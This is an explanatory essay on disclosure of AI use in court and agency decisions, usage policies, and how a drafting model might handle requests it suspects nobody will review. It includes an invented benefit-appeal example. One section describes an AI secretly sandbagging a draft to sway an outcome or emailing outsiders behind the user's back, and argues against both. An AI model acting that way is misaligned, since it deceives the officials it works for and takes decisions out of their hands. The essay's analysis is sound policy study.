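| US federal courts' interim guidance | AI use that the user decides to disclose | Whomever the user chooses | Nothing stated |
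| California judges | Public content made with generative AI, if the judge decides to disclose it | The public | Nothing stated |
| California lawyers | Generative AI use in a court document | The court | Presumably professional discipline |
| California arbitrators | Relying on AI-generated information from outside the record | The parties, beforehand | Nothing stated |
| French agencies | A decision based on algorithmic processing | The person affected | The decision is void if it was fully automated |
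| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | A high-risk system that makes or assists a decision | The person affected | Fines, though countries may spare public bodies |

California also has a notice rule for employers. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on the same day as the arbitration law, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that an employer may not dismiss or discipline someone based solely on an automated system. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the output and must notify the worker when announcing the decision. The worker can then ask what data about them the employer used.

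The word "primarily" creates the same problem as "solely" in the European rules. A manager who adopts a model's recommendation may sincerely believe she relied mainly on her own judgment. If so, she sends no notice, and the worker doesn't learn there is anything to dispute.

### The case for telling people

The main reason to disclose is that people can't challenge something they don't know about. In a speech published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Senator Grassley criticized Neals and Wingate for removing their faulty orders from the public record without explanation. He praised Judge Cronan, in New York, who requires lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they personally reviewed each filing. He encouraged other judges to consider similar rules and hold themselves to the same standard.

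A certificate like Cronan's can also deter carelessness. An official who must write "I compared the summary with the transcript" has to either compare them or lie, and an employer can punish a lie more easily than carelessness.

Notices also help outsiders find repeated errors. Unlike a single claimant, a legal aid office may see fifty refusals. If the refusal letters name the tool that summarized the evidence, the office might notice that the claimants whose medical letters went missing all had summaries from the same tool.

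### Secrecy and empty notices

The most principled objection to disclosure is that judges need privacy to deliberate, as the Chubut tribunal argued when it restored Payalef's conviction. That is a good reason to keep a judge's prompts from the parties, but a weaker reason to hide that she used a tool.

Keeping chatbot use private is also harder to defend when a judge asks the chatbot for facts or for its view of the case. American judges generally may not discuss a pending case privately with one side or with an outsider. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, 2025), a set of guidelines for judges, connects this ban on "ex parte" communication with duties to disclose AI use under local rules. The ban may not strictly apply to a chatbot, because it isn't a person. But if a chatbot gives the judge false information in private, the parties are as unable to correct it as if it had come from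 an outsider.

Another objection is that notices will become meaningless. California's definition of generative AI covers any system that can produce synthetic text, including features of ordinary search engines and word processors, so many lawyers will probably put the same sentence on every filing to be safe. If 95% of sound documents and 95% of faulty ones carry the same notice, a reader can't use it to tell which kind she has.

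A notice is more useful if it states what the model did, what material it used and how a person checked the result. An applicant can't act on "We may use AI to process applications." If the notice reads "A language model summarized your three employment letters, and the officer then read the letters," she knows where to look for a mistake. The officer is also committed to the claim of having read the letters, which could turn out to be false.

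### What disclosure does to trust

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in people who use AI at work. Participants trusted people who admitted using AI less than those who did not mention it, and they trusted people least when somebody else exposed the use. The experiments covered people such as teachers and designers, not officials deciding claims.

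In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia studied AI judges rather than human judges who use AI drafts. In two experiments, people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave reasons that people could follow. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that a machine could not understand the litigant. If the same is true of AI drafts, a notice that describes how a person checked the draft should reduce trust less than one that only mentions AI.

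Some of that lost trust was undeserved. A claimant who accepts a refusal because she thinks an official studied her file has been misled if the official read only a summary. But careful officials lose trust as well, because the claimant can't tell from a notice how well anyone checked the draft.

The experiments also suggest why people hide their use of AI. Suppose that admitting it costs an official an amount *d* in trust, that exposure by somebody else costs *e*, and that the chance of exposure is *q*. Ignoring any duty to be honest, she does better by staying silent when

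q × e < d

If being caught hiding AI use does someone twice as much harm as admitting it, they are better off staying silent whenever the chance of being caught is below 50%. The actual chance is probably far lower, since the appeal judges in Esquel found the chatbot's line in Richeri's judgment by luck. Voluntary disclosures will therefore come mostly from people who are proud of how carefully they use AI.

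### A notice or a log in two earlier cases

The alternative is a log that the software keeps automatically. It would record who used which tool and when, the instructions and documents they gave it, what it produced, and how the final text differed from that output. The parties would not normally see the log, but an appeal court, an ombudsman or an auditor could inspect it if a question arose, or check a random sample of logs.

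In Payalef's case, a notice might have stated that Richeri had used AI to edit point IV. The defence lawyer would then have had a reason to read that point closely, and might have caught the false statement that the court had watched the video. But the notice would have been Richeri's own description, and he could have called the tool an editor whether it had polished his reasons or supplied them. (Accord 5435, the province's AI rules, required neither a notice nor a log.)

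A log of the chat would probably have settled that. If he had pasted in his own reasons and asked for plainer wording, it would have largely removed the suspicion of delegation. If he had pasted in the defence's objections and asked for a rejection, the appeal chamber would have known that the reasons were not his. The log would also have shown whether he consulted the tool before he announced the verdict. An appeal court could have read it in private and given the parties only the part relevant to the appeal, keeping most of his deliberation confidential.

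Adé, the health scientist whose application Canada refused over electrical work, did receive a notice. The disclaimer on her letter gave her lawyer grounds to suspect AI, but it did not identify which parts a model had written. A log would contain any summary the officer saw. If the electrical duties appeared there, the model was probably the source of the error, unless it had been given another applicant's papers. If they did not, the department could quickly rule out the model.

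An employer can log only the tools it controls, so a worker can avoid the log by using a chatbot on her own phone. A record of edits can also make a review look more careful than it was, as it would have for some of the doctors given the AI-drafted messages. A log of asylum or child protection cases would also gather a lot of sensitive information in one place.

Brazil's rule comes closest to this arrangement, though a record that a judge used AI is much less informative than a record of what she asked. A notice would still be useful alongside a log, because without a notice the person affected may never think to ask anyone to check the log.

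### Asking for the file

People can sometimes get part of this information without a notice. European and British data protection law lets a person request a copy of the personal data an organization holds about her, whether or not the decision was automated. A model's summary of her asylum interview is data about her, so the request can cover it even if a caseworker signed the refusal. She could then compare the summary with the transcript and find the wrong date herself.

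An agency can only disclose a summary it kept, and there are exceptions. British law exempts judges' judicial work and lets the Home Office withhold data if releasing it would harm immigration control. Canadian applicants can request the officer's notes on their file, but the notes may not include everything a tool generated. In the United States, federal agencies can often withhold drafts that are part of their internal deliberations. A lawsuit doesn't guarantee the full file either. In the humanities grantees' lawsuit, the government first produced a record that did not mention ChatGPT.

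### Why AI-text detectors cannot fill the gap

A claimant who suspects AI was used might try software built to detect AI writing, which should be more reliable than asking ChatGPT. Early detectors were poor. OpenAI reported that its own caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and withdrew it in 2023. Newer ones are much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the best commercial detector made very few errors of either kind on longer passages.

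Even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human writing will cast suspicion on about 100 decisions if an agency runs it on 10,000 that officials wrote themselves.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not show whether a person or a model made the decision. In Río Negro, where administrative courts draft most of their rulings with AI help, it would flag most rulings without showing which judges had considered the case. It would not flag a ruling if the judge took the result from a chatbot and wrote the reasons herself. It would also miss a refusal typed by a caseworker who relied on a model's faulty summary, since the letter contains none of the model's words.

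## How a model should behave when it suspects nobody will check its draft

AI-text detectors examine a decision after an agency has sent it, but the model that writes the draft receives the request while someone can still change the result. A developer could train the model to respond in ways that make it less likely that someone will sign the draft without reading it. How far the model should go depends on what the request reveals about how the draft will be reviewed.

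### What a request reveals

A model normally receives the user's request, any documents the user supplies, and standing instructions from the organization that set up the tool. It usually isn't told what happens to the draft afterwards, so it can only judge from signs in the request whether anyone will check it.

| Sign in the request | Why it might mean that nobody will check | Innocent explanation |
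|---|---|---|
| The user wants text "ready to sign" | The next step is a signature | The judge has decided and wants a clean copy to read |
| Dozens of near-identical cases arrive together | Nobody has time to read them all | One factory closed and its workers all filed claims |
| The user gives a one-word result and no file | The model will have to invent the reasons | Privacy rules keep the file off outside systems |
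| The user tells the model to remove caveats | Doubts would slow things down | A finished ruling shouldn't contain drafting notes |

A missing file is the hardest of these signs to interpret. After the Victorian child protection case, the regulator told public bodies to keep personal details out of public chatbots. An official who withholds the file for that reason, then checks the draft against it, sends much the same request as one who never opened the file.

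These signs are weak evidence. Suppose that nobody reads one draft in ten, and that "ready to sign" appears in 80% of the requests for those drafts and 60% of the rest. Suppose also that an instruction to remove caveats is twice as common when nobody will read the draft. If the two signs are independent, the odds that a request containing both will go unread are

(1 ÷ 9) × (0.8 ÷ 0.6) × 2 ≈ 0.30

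which is a probability of about 23%. The numbers are invented, but with anything like them, most requests that look suspicious come from people who will check.

A model may lack information about how many cases it is handling. If an agency's software submits each claim separately, nothing in the model's input shows that 400 others arrived that morning, although the agency and the developer can count them.

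Some requests make the lack of human review much clearer. A user may say that the system will send the letter automatically, or ask for a sentence certifying that an officer reviewed evidence the user admits nobody has opened.

### What developers require of their customers

Developers' usage policies, which are contract terms for a model's users, have recently become more specific about official decisions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include insurance, legal matters, migration and essential government services. A year earlier, the policies mentioned only high-stakes "decisions". They now also cover "submissions" and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, so they could apply to a report that a caseworker submits to a court.

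OpenAI does not define human review, and its wording varies. ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on websites. OpenAI's rules for it, *Using Operator in line with our policies*, prohibit automated decisions in sensitive domains without human "involvement", which sounds like a lower bar than review.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is stricter and requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation, with the authority to change it, before anyone acts on it. The person affected must also be told clearly that AI produced the recommendation. Public benefits, insurance claims, asylum and the outcome of civil or administrative cases count as high-risk. Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, though courts may use them for legal research and analysis.

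The disclosure duty goes further than most of the laws on judges and agencies, and it applies more widely than it used to. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* required human oversight and disclosure in high-risk cases only for output that consumers see, which might have excluded a tool that only agency staff used. The current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms.

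Anthropic's exceptions to its high-risk requirements matter a great deal for quiet delegation. The requirements do not apply to internal drafting or summarization that is not itself the final recommendation. A summary of an asylum interview would probably be exempt, even if it left out the fact on which the claim depended. The requirements also do not apply when a model carries out "a decision a person has already made". If a clerk types "the judge has decided to deny", the model has no way to find out whether that is true.

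Customers may also skip human review when the result wholly favours the person affected, such as granting a benefit or approving treatment a clinician ordered. The policy does not extend that exception to granting asylum. Anthropic may agree different terms with some government customers, so an agency's contract could be looser or tighter than the published policy.

Neither company explains how a customer should show that its reviewers catch mistakes. The doctors who missed two thirds of the drafts with errors were qualified, could change every word, and did review the messages in some sense.

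### What developers ask of the models

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Under the Spec, a model should express uncertainty when that uncertainty could affect the user's decision, especially if a mistake could do serious harm. The first version, from May 2024, discouraged clarifying questions when software would receive the answer instead of a person. That is sensible for most programs, since software can't reply, but it would also cover an automated system for drafting refusals, where nobody may be reading the output.

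*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, comes closest to addressing the problem directly. Its standards of good professional conduct for Claude, Anthropic's model, include "Doing careful work even if no one will check it". Claude should also not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people giving it instructions, and a benefit claimant is such a third party. But Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions within her own purview, and the constitution leaves the balance to the model's judgment. Anthropic adds that some of its specialized models don't fully fit the document.

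Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which covers only the company's own MAI models, on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet training models on the code and planned a revised version for late 2026. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the code takes precedence over the policies of the organization deploying the model, which take precedence over the user's preferences. A model must fail at its task rather than meaningfully violate the code, and must not hide information from human auditors. Models must also communicate in ways people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

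Most of these provisions concern whether people can control the AI. An official who signs 50 drafts unread has complete control in that sense, since she could stop or correct the model at any time, but she isn't controlling how the cases are decided. Microsoft leaves that to the deploying organization, which takes responsibility for appropriate use. Its separate *AI Code of Conduct* for customers requires technical controls on applications that act "autonomously or with varying levels of human intervention", so Microsoft clearly anticipates that some decisions will have no reviewer.

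None of these documents seems to cover what a model should do when a customer has promised human review but the request suggests it won't happen.

### Six open responses

A model could respond to a suspicious request in at least six ways without concealing anything. The "operative line" below is the sentence in a ruling that grants or refuses the claim.

| Response | Harm prevented if nobody reviews the draft | Burden on a careful official | How easily a user can ignore it |
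|---|---|---|---|
| Draft as asked | None | None | There is nothing to ignore |
| Tie findings to the record and mark what needs checking | Some, if anyone notices the marks | Low, and it may save time | Easily, by deleting the marks |
| Ask who will decide | Little | Low once, irritating if repeated | Very easily, with a false answer |
| Give arguments for both results | Some | Moderate, with more to read | Fairly easily, by deleting one side |
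| Leave the operative line blank | Some, because somebody has to choose | Low | Less easily, though filling it in takes seconds |
| Decline | Much, if the user has no other tool | High | Easily, by using another model |

People who don't read drafts don't read warnings either. References to the record mostly help officials who were going to check anyway. Only a refusal or a line left blank for the official to fill in interrupts someone who wasn't going to check, and even then the official may fill in the line with no more thought than ticking a box.

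Refusing to draft would prevent few errors and create a lot of work for careful officials. Take 1,000 requests that carry both of the signs in the earlier calculation, so that about 230 drafts will go unread and 770 will be properly checked. If writing a decision by hand takes 40 minutes, refusing all 1,000 gives the careful officials about 513 hours of extra work. If 5% of drafts are wrong, refusal prevents at most 12 unread errors, which is more than 40 hours of work for each. That could be justified in asylum cases, where an error may send someone back to danger. But refusal prevents that many only if the careless officials then consider the cases themselves and get them right, and many would open another chatbot instead. Marks that take a careful reader one minute per draft would add about 13 hours in total.

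Asking who will decide is more useful than the table suggests. If the agency keeps a log, answering "I will, and I have read the file" commits a person much as signing a certificate would. It seems worth asking once at the start of a batch, because people who were asked on every case would soon answer without thinking.

The right response depends on the evidence. References and marks are worth including in every draft that affects someone's rights. It makes sense to leave the operative line blank when the material supports either result and nobody has said which one the decision-maker chose. A model should decline to write findings about a file it hasn't received, though it can still supply a template. It should also decline to certify that a draft was reviewed when the user has said nobody reviewed it.

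Some requests leave no room to raise doubts alongside an answer. DOGE, for example, limited ChatGPT's answers about the humanities grants to 120 characters, so a model could have raised a serious doubt only by using those few words for it or by breaking the format.

### A benefit appeal drafted three ways

The following case is invented. A clerk in a state unemployment appeals office pastes in an appeal by a warehouse packer and asks for a denial, ready to sign, with no notes or caveats. The material contains these facts:

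- The employer dismissed her on 6 March for missing shifts on 3, 4 and 5 March without calling in.
- She testified that she texted her shift lead on the morning of 3 March to say that her son was in hospital and she would be out until the 6th.
- The shift lead did not testify. A personnel manager did, and knew of no text.
- The exhibit list has six entries. Exhibit 4 is "claimant, phone image", and it is the only one that the clerk did not paste in.

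State law refuses benefits for misconduct, which means deliberate disregard of the employer's interests, and the employer has to prove it.

**Drafting as asked** would produce something like this:

> Having considered the entire record, the referee finds that the claimant missed three shifts without notifying her employer. No document supports her testimony that she sent a text message. The employer has proved misconduct. The referee denies the claim.

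The draft reads well, and a busy referee would probably sign it. But the statement that no document supports her may be false, since Exhibit 4 could be a picture of the text. The opening words are also a problem because they resemble the agriculture secretary's statement in the *Morgan* case, and the model has no information about whether the referee considered anything.

**Tying findings to the record** gives the clerk the denial she asked for, with the weak point exposed:

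> 1. The claimant missed her shifts on 3, 4 and 5 March (Exhibit 1; claimant's testimony).
> 2. She did not notify her employer (personnel manager's testimony). CHECK BEFORE SIGNING: She testified that she texted her shift lead on 3 March. Exhibit 4, "phone image", was not in the material supplied. If it shows that text, this finding is probably wrong and the result may change.
> 3. The employer has proved misconduct. The referee denies the claim.
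>
> Material the referee reviewed: ____

**Arguing both results and leaving the operative line blank** puts the choice first:

> The referee needs to decide whether the claimant told her shift lead on 3 March that she would be absent. If she did, she gave notice of a family emergency before the first missed shift, and the employer has not shown deliberate disregard of its interests. If she did not, she missed three shifts without notice although she was able to send a message, and the employer can argue that this was deliberate. The referee ____ the claim.

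Suppose the referee has already looked at Exhibit 4 and found that the text is dated 6 March, after the absences. If she has the second draft, she deletes the mark, adds a sentence about the date and signs. If she has the third, the clerk must assemble a ruling from its parts, which is irritating if the referee had told her exactly what to write. But the third draft is better if the clerk was only guessing what the referee wanted, because the referee can't issue it without answering the question the case depends on.

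The second draft seems the best default, although it breaks the instruction about notes. The model should tell the clerk that it broke the instruction and why. It could instead put the warning only in its reply, but then the referee might never see it. If the clerk still insists on text without notes, the model can remove the note and repeat the warning in its reply, but it should not write that no document supports the claimant.

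A visible mark is useful even if everyone ignores it. The appeal judges could tell from the stray chatbot line in Payalef's judgment that something had gone wrong, but not which facts to doubt. If "CHECK BEFORE SIGNING" survives into the packer's ruling, she learns both that nobody read the ruling properly and which finding to appeal.

The second and third drafts show the problem only because the exhibit list showed it. If the clerk had pasted in only the employer's form, all three drafts would have left out the text message.

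### Why the model should not act in secret

A model with reason to think that the referee will sign anything could try to help the packer by writing a deliberately weak denial that an appeal court would overturn. Claude's constitution forbids this. In a passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude either to do its best or to make clear where it is holding back, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Claude need not give its reasons for declining, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". The post adds that being open about holding back is a good rule for people too.

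There are also practical reasons for the rule. The model may be wrong that nobody will check its draft, and then a careful referee gets bad reasons for what may be a correct decision. If it is right, the packer still loses at first, and she may not appeal. Once officials know that a model sometimes weakens its work on purpose, they have to search every draft for sabotage as well as mistakes, and tests of its accuracy become much less informative.

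Secretly weakening the draft would also be quiet delegation. The model would be trying to settle the outcome by its own assessment, without telling the people involved. The claimant might prefer that outcome, but the model would still not have permission to choose it.

Going behind the user's back, for example by emailing the claimant or an ombudsman, has similar problems. The model has seen only part of one file and can't ring the referee to check. Its message could reveal confidential information. If it wrongly reported even 1% of a million careful officials, it would accuse 10,000 of them. Anthropic's constitution therefore rules out unauthorized whistleblowing for now.

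The drawback of this restraint is that an official acting in bad faith can delete an open warning and send the refusal anyway. But the agency can give the model permission to report in advance, for example through a rule that the tool copies every "check before signing" mark to a supervisor, and tell its staff about the rule.

### Whether models do this and whether people listen

No published experiment seems to have tested models on requests like the clerk's, but the nearest evidence suggests that models are more compliant than people. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct either a human or a language model to report results in tasks where lying paid more. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced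 this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The study applies only partly here, because a request for a denial is not dishonest in itself and developers have since replaced the models tested. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a model will object where a conscientious clerk would.

Noticing that Exhibit 4 is missing is a separate skill. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions they could not properly answer, including some that lacked necessary information. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. Newer models may do better. The test questions were also short, whereas a model can check an exhibit list for a specific gap.

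*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, used an automated classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Roughly one conversation in 6,000 had severe potential for distorted actions, such as sending a message that Claude had scripted and that didn't reflect the sender's own values. Users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, so a developer that trains a model to win good ratings could make the problem worse.

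The figure of one in 6,000 is a poor guide to how often officials delegate decisions, because the study measured harm to the user's own autonomy. A caseworker who uses a model's draft to clear her backlog has acted on her own wishes. The claimant, who wasn't in the conversation, loses out.

There is some evidence that people heed a model's doubts. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from what looked like an AI search engine. When its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and got more answers right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Some people followed wrong answers even with the first-person wording.

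*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without making the answers more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence. This should worry anyone who reads draft refusals, since a refusal that looks thorough has several pages of explanation.

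Human preferences may partly explain why models rarely express doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined the human ratings that developers use in training and found a bias against text that expressed uncertainty. They also found that models seldom expressed doubt unprompted, even when their answers were wrong.

None of these experiments involved officials with a file to check. A clerk with a quota has a reason to ignore doubts about a file, while a participant gains nothing by ignoring doubts about a medical answer. The experiments also tested general statements of doubt, whereas a note like "Exhibit 4 is missing" is specific and takes a minute to act on. People might heed such notes more often, but somebody should test that before an agency relies on it.

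### Whether this is the model's business

Many officials would object that none of this is up to the model. A referee is appointed by law, her agency trains and supervises her, and an appeal court corrects her. Officials know what review takes place, while the model has seen only one pasted file. It is somewhat presumptuous for a private company's software to question whether a judge will read her own ruling. If the company also decides which requests look suspicious, it gains influence over public decisions that nobody voted to give it.

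Developers partly agree. OpenAI writes, "We assume the very best of our users," and adds that its rules do not replace legal requirements or professional duties. Anthropic's constitution says Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse. If a model lectures every clerk, clerks will also learn to skip its warnings or switch to a model that lectures less.

The objection is strong against a model that declines or keeps asking who will decide. But calling the model paternalistic isn't quite accurate, because paternalism means overriding someone for her own good, and here the person at risk is the claimant, who never agreed to the official's choice of tool. The institutional safeguards also failed in several of the cases where AI use is established. The Victorian manager signed the report about the doll, and the drafts in New Jersey and Mississippi reached the docket without the usual review.

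O'Keefe et al. (2025), in the *Fordham Law Review*, argue that current models understand ordinary legal texts well enough for the law to impose duties on them directly. Such duties would help when a model is asked to certify a review that never happened. They would help less with the packer's appeal, because drafting a denial is lawful and the breach comes later, when the referee signs without considering the case. A model that obeyed every law would still have to guess whether the referee was going to consider the case before signing.

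The better answer to the objection is that the model's most useful response is to mark gaps in every draft, which doesn't require guessing who will read it. A good clerk would tell the referee about a missing exhibit whether she thought the referee careful or lazy, and nobody would call her presumptuous.

The agency can also ask for this behaviour itself, which largely removes the complaint that a private company is interfering. Nevada, whose tool missed some documents in early tests, could require each draft to list any documents the model did not receive or could not read, and to leave the result blank for the referee to enter.
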